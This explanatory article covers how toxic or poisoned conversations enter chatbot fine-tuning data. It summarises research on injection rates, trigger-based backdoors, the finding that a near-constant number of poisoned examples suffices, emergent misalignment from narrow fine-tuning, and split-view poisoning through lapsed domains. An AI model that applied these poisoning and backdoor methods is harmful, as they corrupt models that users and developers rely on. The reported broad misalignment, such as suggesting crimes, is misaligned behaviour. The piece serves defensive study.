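# How toxic conversations get into chatbot fine-tuning data

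## How a chatbot is fine-tuned and where its conversations come from

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Most developers start with a base model, which someone has already trained on a very large body of text, and train it further on a much smaller set of conversations that suit their purpose, such as customer support or companionship. This further training is called fine-tuning. The chatbot learns its subject and manner from those conversations, along with any insults, prejudice or callousness they contain.

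Small firms and hobbyists can fine-tune a model. One common method, LoRA, reduces the computing power needed by freezing the original model and training only a small set of added numbers. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell fine-tuning as a service, according to *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending chatbots against toxic training data. However, OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

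### From conversations to training examples

Before training, developers cut each conversation into context-response pairs. The context is the last few turns, and the response is whatever came next.

In an invented exchange on a hobby forum, Ana writes that she has signed up for a pottery class, and Ben asks which one. Ana says it's the Tuesday class and adds that she is nervous. Ben tells her to stay home, and Ana answers with two words. If each reply is paired with up to three preceding turns as context, these five turns make four pairs.

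| Pair | Context | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's news | "Nice, which one?" |
| 2 | Ana's news, Ben's question | "Tuesday's. I'm nervous, I'm so clumsy." |
| 3 | Ana's news, Ben's question, Ana's worry | "Stay home, then. Nobody wants to watch you fail." |
| 4 | Ben's question, Ana's worry, Ben's insult | "Wow, okay." |

In the third pair, Ben's insult is the reply the chatbot learns to give a nervous person. It became a training target because it was the next turn, not because anyone chose it. In the fourth pair, the same insult is part of the context, so it affects only what the chatbot learns to say after abuse.

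Training then adjusts the model so that each response becomes more probable given its context. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, write the quantity to maximise for one pair as a log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(M_\theta, c, r) = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the context and $r$ is the response, which consists of $|r|$ tokens (words or pieces of words). $M_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $r_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the response, based on the context and the tokens before it. For example, a three-token insult might start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the sum of their logarithms is about −4.6.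 If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.2 and the sum is about −1.6, so the insult becomes twenty times as likely in that context.

No term in the sum depends on whether the response is kind or cruel. A model that fitted its data perfectly would insult nervous people about as often as the people in the data did. Real fine-tuning does not fit the data that closely, because the base model already has tendencies, but it does move the model toward that rate.

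The developer also decides whose turns serve as targets. Assistants today usually learn only from the assistant's side of the conversation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training on the user's text wastes effort and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model built largely for programming, describes two ways of training only on assistant turns. For one version of the model, every assistant turn in a conversation is a target. For the other, which reasons before it answers, only the last assistant turn in a sample is a target, so the developers expand a long conversation into as many as five samples, each ending at a different turn.

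Fine-tuning is not always limited to the assistant's replies. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used free training tool, the software trains by default on the whole of a conversation stored as a list of messages. It trains only on the reply if the data is already split into prompt and completion, or if the developer turns on a setting that limits training to assistant turns. A developer who keeps the default for message lists therefore trains the model to produce the users' insults as well as the assistant's answers to them.

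In online learning, a released chatbot keeps training on its recent conversations. Weeks and colleagues dropped every pair whose response came from the chatbot, because a chatbot trained on its own replies would reinforce its own mistakes. This left the users' turns as the targets. An abusive user's words would only be context for an ordinary assistant, but in this setting they become the responses the chatbot is trained to produce.

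Cutting conversations into pairs produces too many to read individually. In *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019) turned 3.7 billion Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018 into 727 million pairs. Each reply became a response, with the chain of comments above it as context, so a comment with twelve replies could appear in the context of twelve pairs but as a response only once. The filters they describe concern length and deleted text. They also built pairs from film subtitles by treating each line as the response to the line before. The two lines might come from the same speaker or from different scenes, so the "response" may not have been a reply at all.

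### When a response counts as toxic

Ben's insult would be unpleasant in any conversation, but many replies are harmful only in context. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore define a chatbot as toxic if its responses, read alongside the last few turns, could cause a user harm or distress.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, made this distinction testable. They first showed annotators the response alone and, if it passed, showed it again with its context. Responses that passed alone but failed in context went into their dataset, DiaSafety, as unsafe examples. For instance, "I think so" is harmless on its own but expresses agreement with racism when it answers a racist generalisation.

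Open abuse, such as slurs and threats, fails on the first reading. Three other kinds of toxic response come up throughout the research on chatbots, and all three can pass it:

- Agreeing with a toxic remark. A user applauds a man for settling a matter with violence, and the chatbot says it would like to see that happen.
- Voicing a stereotype. A user mentions a flight over Cape Verde, and the chatbot supposes that the people there are lazy.
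- Ignoring signs of distress. Sun and colleagues call this risk ignorance. Their example goes further than the name: a user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the chatbot answers approvingly.

Wording is the poorest guide to harm when a user is in distress, because even a cheerful reply can be harmful. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which uses the same dataset to study hidden escalation in chatbots, treats compliance or neutral engagement as a possible safety failure even without toxic language.

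Researchers agree less on borderline cases. Sun and colleagues count unqualified medical advice as unsafe, while Cheruvu and colleagues leave it out because they consider the field too narrow. Sun and colleagues also define a category for taking sides on a sensitive topic, but they include no data for it because what counts as sensitive varies so much between regions, cultures and individuals. Any estimate of how much data is "toxic" depends on which categories researchers count.

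### Injection rate and response toxicity rate

Experiments on toxic data report two percentages, one for what went into the training and one for what came out.

The injection rate is the toxic share of the training data, but the two papers that provide much of the evidence count it differently. Weeks and colleagues count conversations, and treat a conversation as toxic if it contains at least one injected toxic utterance. Cheruvu and colleagues count pairs, so 12,000 toxic pairs in a training set of 40,000 make a rate of 30%. The difference can be large. The conversations of Weeks and colleagues had ten turns, five of them from the user, so 24,000 conversations yielded 120,000 pairs. If a tenth of those conversations had one toxic user turn each, the injection rate would be 10% by conversations and 2% by pairs. The two rates would match only if every user turn in that tenth were toxic.

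The response toxicity rate is the percentage of test contexts to which the finished chatbot gives a toxic response. It depends heavily on which contexts are used. Cheruvu and colleagues tested with 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic contexts, but report figures only for the toxic ones because the rate for the others was close to zero. A rate of 20% in their results therefore means that the chatbot replies toxically one time in five when the user has already brought up something toxic, and is not a measure of how often it does so in ordinary small talk.

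Each team counted toxic replies with a classifier tuned to avoid false alarms, even though it would miss some toxic replies as a result. For open abuse, 91% of the replies flagged by Cheruvu and colleagues' classifier were toxic, and it caught 60% of all the toxic replies. If it did equally well on the chatbots' own replies, a measured rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 30%. Their classifier also used the context of each reply, whereas Weeks and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia comments, which probably makes it weaker on replies that are toxic only in context. Because the classifiers differ, rates from the two papers should not be ranked together.

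### Poisoning, contamination and harm from elsewhere

The same toxic pair can get into the data through poisoning or incidental contamination. In poisoning, an adversary deliberately places harmful examples in the data so that a model will learn from them. Incidental contamination is harmful material that is in the data for any other reason. For example, the data may include an insult that someone posted on Reddit in 2016 to hurt a stranger, without thinking of chatbots.

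Official guidance makes a similar distinction, though not quite the same one. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes an online information sheet on AI data security that treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified or "poisoned" data, and data drift as separate areas of risk. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes poisoned data as deliberately inserted, while supply-chain risk includes both manipulation and degradation by outsiders. Cheruvu and colleagues use the word more loosely, to include "incidental" poisoning. A pair's log-likelihood doesn't depend on its author's intent, but the narrower sense is more useful to a defender because only an adversary can choose where to place a pair and adapt it to the defences.

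Some toxic responses don't come from the fine-tuning data. When Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on only clean conversations, the chatbots still gave toxic responses to between 2.5% and 13.1% of toxic contexts. They attribute this to toxicity inherited from the base models. That is plausible, although at rates this low some of the flagged responses may be false positives from the classifier. The base models were also small and are now dated (the largest was a LLaMA-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters), so although the figures show that inheritance happens, they can't be used to estimate its rate in current systems.

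Even the people who trained a model can find it hard to trace a behavior to its source. In early runs, Mellum 2 kept introducing itself as an assistant developed by Google, although its developers had used no Google model to generate training data. They fixed this by adding examples in which the model gives its own name.

Many chatbots retrieve documents or web pages while composing an answer, and a harmful page can produce a harmful answer. The page serves as context for that answer and doesn't change the model's parameters, so removing the page removes the effect, whereas a model keeps what it learned from a pair in fine-tuning even after the developer deletes the file. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute, also separates poisoning from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will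 retrieve.

### Five routes into the dataset

Cheruvu and colleagues list five ways in which toxic conversations can reach a fine-tuning dataset:

1. An adversary builds a conversation dataset with toxic examples in it and shares it on a public repository such as Hugging Face, where developers look for training data.
2. An adversary joins a forum as an ordinary user and posts toxic conversations there. A developer later scrapes the forum.
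3. A developer gets the data from an outside supplier, and the supplier poisons them.
4. A released chatbot learns from its recent conversations, and an adversary poses as a normal user in order to supply toxic ones.
5. No adversary is involved. The developer collects conversations from a place such as Reddit, where toxic exchanges are known to occur.

In each case, the data arrives as a file of pairs. What a defender can conclude from the file depends on how it was created, which four questions help clarify.

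The publisher of a poisoned dataset can write both the contexts and the responses, while an adversary who talks to a released chatbot writes only one side of the conversation and has to work with whatever the chatbot and other users say.

A supplier of conversations decides what goes into the delivery and in what proportion. Someone posting on a forum has no such control, because the developer's scraper determines which posts are collected, and a few posts may be a tiny fraction of the millions gathered.

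A check applies only to the copy of the data that was checked. If the developer downloads the data again later, or if new conversations come in every week, the earlier result may no longer hold.

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by their goals, their access and their knowledge of the learning process. That knowledge matters a great deal here, because an attacker who knows the defender's checks can write toxic conversations to get past them. A check's error rate on such text can be far higher than the rate measured on abuse that people wrote for other people.

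Cheruvu and colleagues treat only the data as suspect. Their defender trusts the base model, the training code, settings and machines, and the system that runs the finished chatbot for its users, but does not know what kind of toxic language the dataset contains, or how much. They aim to limit the toxicity the chatbot learns in fine-tuning, so they do not address toxicity that comes from the base model.

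These assumptions simplify the problem, since any toxicity beyond the base model's own must then have come from the conversations. They are also optimistic, because the paper allows the base model to be an existing chatbot, and a developer can easily start from a stranger's work. Weeks and colleagues counted over 2,100 chatbot models that users had uploaded to Hugging Face by 2023. Online learning weakens the assumption further, because each round of training starts from the chatbot that the previous round produced. If toxic conversations got through once, the next round starts from a model that has already learned from them.

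## How much toxic data it takes to change a chatbot

Weeks and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as the first systematic study of deliberately injected toxicity in chatbots that keep learning after release, as Microsoft's Tay did when Twitter users turned it abusive in 2016. They increased the amount of toxic data in steps and measured the chatbots' replies at each one. Their chatbots are tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a model a company would fine-tune today. The pattern across those steps is more useful because it bears on the claim, repeated in later papers, that 1% toxic data is enough to change a chatbot.

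### Two chatbots and their simulated users

The smaller of the two chatbots, DD-BART, had 140 million parameters. The team made it by fine-tuning a base model called BART on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Meta had fine-tuned on conversations chosen for empathy, personality, knowledge and engagingness.

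Experiments with human users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so the researchers used other chatbots as the users. Each conversation opened with a line from PersonaChat, a collection of friendly conversations between crowd workers. In 1% to 40% of the conversations, depending on the experiment, an automated malicious user took part and made every one of its turns toxic. Each chatbot then trained on 60,000 context-response pairs drawn at random from the 120,000 available. The researchers repeated every setting five times.

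The toxic turns came from one of three sources: abusive tweets picked without regard to the conversation, a BART model trained on toxic Reddit replies, or GPT-J, a larger language model prompted to be rude. In each trial, the finished chatbot answered 1,000 clean (non-toxic) contexts from PersonaChat and 1,000 toxic ones from Reddit. The table gives the response toxicity rate in per cent, from the least to the most effective source.

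| Conversations with toxic turns | DD-BART, clean contexts | DD-BART, toxic contexts | BlenderBot, clean contexts | BlenderBot, toxic contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.06–0.12 | 9.6–13.8 | 0.10–0.20 | 4.6–4.7 |
| 5% | 0.58–0.98 | 14.0–24.3 | 0.26–1.1 | 17.2–22.7 |
| 10% | 0.58–3.4 | 17.6–37.8 | 0.28–2.7 | 24.4–31.8 |
| 20% | 0.94–12.2 | 23.3–52.9 | 0.44–5.6 | 33.3–39.2 |
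| 30% | 1.5–22.0 | 31.3–60.5 | 0.56–7.6 | 36.9–43.2 |
| 40% | 1.9–35.4 | 34.8–66.5 | 0.86–8.7 | 40.6–45.6 |

As the amount of toxic fine-tuning data increases, replies to toxic contexts worsen quickly at first and then more slowly. Replies to clean contexts hardly change at first, and only the toxic Reddit chatbot gave toxic replies to more than 3% of clean contexts.

The toxic contexts in the test came only from Reddit threads in which a person had answered toxicity with more toxicity. The team chose these threads to provoke the chatbot as much as possible, so ordinary rude users might see lower rates of toxic replies. However, the classifier caught only 65.9% of the toxic comments in its own test data, so it probably missed some of the chatbot's toxic replies, which would make the measured rates too low.

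The source of the toxic turns mattered as much as the amount. At 30%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 22% of clean contexts after training on the toxic Reddit chatbot's turns, but to only 1.5% after training on tweets. Weeks and colleagues think the chatbot's replies were easier to learn because they fit the conversation better. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J's replies were also generated to fit the conversation, and training on them produced a rate of only 2%. DD-BART and the toxic Reddit chatbot were both built from BART, so DD-BART may have learned that chatbot's wording more easily. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

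### The chatbot trained on empathetic conversations

At 30%, BlenderBot's worst result on clean contexts was 7.6%, against 22% for DD-BART. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's curated training conversations made it more resistant. This is plausible, but the two chatbots also differed in size and training. DD-BART went through about 45,000 updates in each trial, and BlenderBot went through about 2,800 larger ones.

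Most of the gap at 30% also comes from a single source of toxic turns. When the toxic turns came from GPT-J, both chatbots gave toxic replies to about 2% of clean contexts, while BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 43% of toxic contexts and DD-BART to 31%. At 1%, BlenderBot gave fewer toxic replies than DD-BART to toxic contexts, whichever source the toxic turns came from.

The 2026 *Optimus* paper suggests that any resistance depends on the kind of toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on friendly conversations mixed with one of two toxic collections. The first contained offensive replies such as insults, threats and hate speech. The second contained replies that agree with toxic remarks, voice stereotypes or ignore signs of distress. The table gives the response toxicity rate on toxic contexts, with no defence in place.

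| Base model | Offensive replies, 30% of pairs | Agreement, stereotypes and ignored distress, 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 14.2% | 69.9% |
| BART | 22.8% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 50.8% | 59.6% |

BlenderBot learned the fewest insults, but its training in empathy gave it little protection against the other collection, where 2,200 pairs were enough to produce a rate of about 70%. LLaMA-2-Chat was the most affected by offensive replies, although Meta had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Each collection had its own classifier and test contexts, so the two columns can be compared only roughly, but the three models within a column were given the same test.

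These 2026 measurements still come from small, older models, and the team tested each collection at a single dose. They show that a small, safety-trained model can learn a lot of toxicity, but not how little toxic data that takes.

### Is 1% enough?

Cheruvu and colleagues, citing the 2023 paper, write that a training set needs only 1% toxic samples to inject toxicity. This is true for toxic contexts, where poisoning 1% of conversations raised the share of replies that were toxic from about 0.6% to between 5% and 14%.

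In clean contexts, the highest rate of toxic replies was 0.20%, or ten of the 5,000 replies across five trials, compared with two for the same chatbot without any toxic data. Someone making small talk with that chatbot would almost never notice a difference. Weeks and colleagues tested no proportion of toxic data between zero and 1%, so 1% isn't necessarily the minimum needed to change a chatbot.

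Counting conversations instead of pairs makes little difference here, because the malicious user made all of its turns toxic. One per cent of conversations is therefore at most about 600 of the 60,000 pairs, or fewer if ordinary users also spoke in the poisoned conversations.

The gap between clean and toxic contexts probably comes from the rest of the training data. At a 1% injection rate, nearly every friendly remark is followed by a friendly reply. Abusive remarks rarely occur outside the poisoned conversations, where the next user turn is usually abusive too. Toxic replies therefore make up about 1% of all replies but most replies to abuse, so the model can learn to answer abuse with abuse while staying polite otherwise.

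The same explanation fits the *Optimus* results, where the rate for non-toxic contexts stayed near zero even with 30% toxic pairs. The toxic and friendly pairs came from different datasets, so the model could often infer from the context which kind of reply should follow. In Weeks and colleagues' study, malicious users put abuse directly after friendly turns, and the rate for clean contexts rose. Neither team tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the toxic share of replies to particular kinds of message, such as those from users in distress, matters more to defenders than the toxic share of the whole dataset.

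### Toxicity behind a trigger

Weeks and colleagues also tried to make the chatbots toxic only when a particular trigger word appeared in the conversation. In each poisoned conversation, two of the five user turns were toxic and followed a friendly remark containing the trigger. Poisoning 10% of the conversations therefore meant poisoning about 4% of the pairs, or 2,400 of the 60,000.

When 1% of conversations were poisoned, the trigger mostly failed. Average rates of toxic replies to contexts containing it ranged from 0.1% to 7.4%, and the trials behind the highest average varied so much that the trigger had evidently worked in some and not in others. At 10%, DD-BART replied toxically to 75–82% of contexts with the trigger, and at 30% to 90–97%. At both levels, it replied toxically to at most 3.3% of contexts without the trigger, so a developer who tested it with ordinary small talk could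 easily miss the problem.

BlenderBot's results depended on how varied the toxic turns were. At 30%, the trigger worked in 2.2% of contexts when the toxic replies came from a chatbot that varied them, but in 99.5% when they came from a more repetitive version. Repetitive replies are also easier for a defender to find by searching the data for near-duplicates.

In earlier work on text classifiers, triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned. Weeks and colleagues conclude that chatbots are harder to poison this way, at least when the adversary writes only one side of the conversation.

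### Share or number

Every trial in the 2023 study used 60,000 pairs, so the share of toxic pairs and their number always rose together. The results are equally consistent with the share or the number determining the outcome. Adding clean data lowers the share but not the number, so it would help a defender only if the share determines the outcome.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Their main experiments concern pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were too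 few, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. In a separate experiment with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, how well a trigger switched the output from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the chatbot case. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples at random into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number needed for a given success rate barely changed with dataset size. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, behaved similarly but needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests. The team couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish its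 method. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their results. The one for Llama is

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore costs the adversary three more examples. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is safer to rely on the weak dependence on $n$ than on the exact numbers.

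The required number also depends on how the developer trains. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, about 20 had to be poisoned for a success rate above 80% at a high learning rate (the size of the adjustment made at each step), compared with 90 at a low one. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought Llama's success rate close to zero.

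There is good reason to doubt that general toxicity follows the same rule, because all of these behaviours had a trigger, a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain. Clean examples never show the model a different response to the trigger, so a hundred thousand of them contradict the poisoned examples no more than a thousand do. In the experiments on harmful requests, the team also added one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned one, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned however much harmless material surrounded them.

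General toxicity is different, because every friendly reply to an ordinary remark is a counterexample. A larger clean dataset contains more of these, so the toxic share should matter more. Toxicity in response to abuse probably falls in between, since extra clean conversations help only if they include decent replies to abuse. This is an inference from how training works. Souly and colleagues say they explored only a narrow subset of triggered behaviours, and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

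Suppose an adversary gets 600 toxic pairs into a dataset. The table compares the two rules, using the 2023 results for 1% and assuming the effect grows linearly between zero and 1%.

| | 60,000 pairs in total | 600,000 pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 1% | 0.1% |
| Toxic replies to toxic contexts, if the share decides | 5–14% | about 1–2% |
| Toxic replies to toxic contexts, if the number decides | 5–14% | 5–14% |

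If the harm depends on the share of toxic pairs, ten times as much data removes most of it, and the adversary would need 6,000 pairs to restore it, but if it depends on their number, the extra data doesn't help. The effect of filtering also depends on which one matters. A filter that catches 90% of the toxic pairs leaves 60. That is only 0.1% of the smaller dataset, but 60 examples are within the range that was enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German.

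A defender who can't rule out a trigger should therefore plan around the number of toxic pairs that could remain. Larger models may not be safer either. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, which concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. When contamination is incidental, it matters less whether the defender plans around the number of toxic pairs or their share, because a larger scrape of the same forum brings in toxic and clean replies in about the same proportion.

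### Whether the harm stays narrow

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also cause kinds of harm that the data does not contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

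Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it from code to advice. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any one field made the model misaligned in general. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot.

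To find out why, the team compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A small, narrow dataset may therefore have a broad effect by strengthening a character the model already learned in pretraining.

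The main weakness in applying this research to chatbot data is the share of bad data. In the original experiment, every assistant reply contained insecure code. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the degree of misalignment depended on the share that were incorrect. The toxic persona feature became more active starting at 5% incorrect data, and its activity sometimes rose before tests of the model's answers showed a problem. But the feature can become more active without the model behaving harmfully, so this result doesn't show that 5% incorrect data is enough to make a model misaligned.

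Follow-up studies in 2026 used newer and larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, the bigger with 397 billion parameters. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found the largest change in deception, which rose by 23 percentage points, compared with a 13-point change on a broader test of alignment. It also cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the effect does not occur in every model. The damage also varies between questions within a single model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later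 answer badly.

The evidence on whether safety training helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned as the standard one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that, among the models it tested, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment, but notes that they may just have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

None of this directly tests toxic conversations. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so an ordinary insult might not count. Cheruvu and colleagues did check their chatbots for toxic replies, but a near-zero rate in friendly small talk doesn't rule out bad advice on other subjects.

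Most of the strong results also come from text that a model was prompted to write. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. That is mildly reassuring for developers mainly worried about abuse in old forum posts. The problem may still start with human writing, though, because the model has to learn the malicious character somewhere. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the features that control misalignment in four openly available models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

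## Datasets shared on public repositories

A developer who needs conversations for fine-tuning can often download them for free. Hugging Face alone hosts over 100,000 public datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), and anyone with an account can add another. On this route, someone publishes a conversation dataset on such a site, and a developer who may know nothing about the publisher downloads and trains on it.

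### What the publisher controls

The publisher writes or selects both sides of every conversation, so an adversary can write a nervous remark and an insulting reply to fit it. The publisher also decides which speaker the file marks as the assistant. If the developer trains only on assistant turns, this determines whose turns become training targets. The publisher also provides any other labels, such as a column that marks conversations as safe, and the dataset's description, including any claim to have filtered the data.

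Someone who plants text on other people's web pages has much less control than someone who publishes a dataset. Crawlers may miss the planted text, and filters may remove it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) analyses whether such text survives into the training data. A published dataset skips this crawling and filtering, so only the developer's own checks can keep the toxic pairs from reaching the model.

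The publisher can also alter an existing dataset instead of writing a new one. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the adversary alters some of the written reasoning in a harmless dataset and uploads the result to GitHub or Hugging Face. A model trained on the altered copy gives biased answers on a task the dataset doesn't cover, so a developer who searched the data for examples of that task would find none. The study doesn't deal with toxic conversations, but an altered copy of a well-known conversation dataset would look just as familiar to people downloading it.

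The publisher can't know who will use the data, which base model they will start from, or what other data they will mix in. Mixing in clean data from other sources does little against a trigger, but it probably reduces general toxicity.

Developers shouldn't assume that mixing in clean data always helps. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. Its experiments used small open-weight models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls or a habit of answering in another language, although one involved misaligned behaviour in conversation. These results make dilution an unreliable defence, but they don't show that it would backfire with ordinary insults.

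### Fixed copies and lists of addresses

Text takes up little space, so a publisher can usually store the conversations themselves in the repository, and everyone who downloads a given version gets the same file. Other datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer fetches the content later. Large image collections often work this way because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images with their captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes.

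The content at a web address can change after the publisher has listed the address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the developer who later downloads the content sees something different from what the people who compiled the list saw. An adversary can do this without breaking into anything, by buying a domain that lapsed when its owner stopped paying for it and changing what its addresses return. The list then pairs the original caption with the adversary's replacement image.

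An adversary could have spent 60 dollars to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That share is roughly 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. COYO-700M already contained links to lapsed domains when it was released, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded from such lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without returning any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on their own model, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

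The researchers then looked for evidence that somebody had already done this, and found none. They searched for domains that had changed hands and begun to return different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. However, about four million domains in that dataset had at least one changed image, so the sample covered only a small part of the places where an attack could have been.

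### From images to conversations

Split-view poisoning can affect conversation data only when the developer fetches the text separately. Publishers rarely need to share links instead of text to save storage, but they might still link to forum threads for privacy or copyright reasons. An adversary who took over one of those pages would have more control than in the image case, where the caption stays fixed in the list, because a forum page holds both the context and the response.

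A lot of conversation data comes from a few very large sites, whose domains are unlikely to expire, so buying expired domains would probably work best against lists that draw on many small forums.

The 0.01% figure doesn't apply well to small lists of pairs. Image datasets are so large that this share amounts to tens of thousands of images, but 0.01% of a list of 60,000 pairs would be six pairs. An adversary with that share would need a list of 500,000 pairs to control even 50. However, one lapsed forum could make up far more than 0.01% of a small list.

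The owner of a dataset on Hugging Face can upload a new version at any time, and a developer who loads the dataset by name normally gets the latest one. Two developers who load the same dataset at different times can therefore get different conversations. Requesting a specific version avoids this, but the developer still needs to read that version, not an earlier one, to know what it contains.

### What a hash proves

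A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. Carlini and colleagues recommended SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The maintainer computes $h = H(x)$ from the original content $x$ and publishes $h$ with the list. The developer computes $H(x')$ from the downloaded content $x'$ and discards the content unless $H(x') = h$.

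Six of the ten datasets adopted these integrity checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But a hash helps only if someone checks it. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, the team found only one that verified them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes at all.

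Strict hash checks also reject usable data when the content is hosted on other people's websites. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize and re-encode their images, and these harmless changes fail a hash check as an attack would. Forum text would have the same problem, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as inserting an insult does. A fixed copy of a conversation dataset does not have this problem, since nobody has a legitimate reason to alter the file during distribution.

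A matching hash proves only that the developer's copy is identical to the one the maintainer hashed, not that the original was sound. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset can publish a correct hash with it, and the toxic pairs will pass the check. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume honest maintainers, but a developer who downloads a conversation dataset from a stranger can't be sure the maintainer is honest.

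The hash also has to come from somewhere safe. If it sits on the same page as the file, an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can replace both. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public record of what each maintainer releases, like the existing one for website certificates, so that maintainers couldn't quietly give different data to different people. Such a record would expose a later substitution, but it wouldn't help with a dataset that was toxic from the start.

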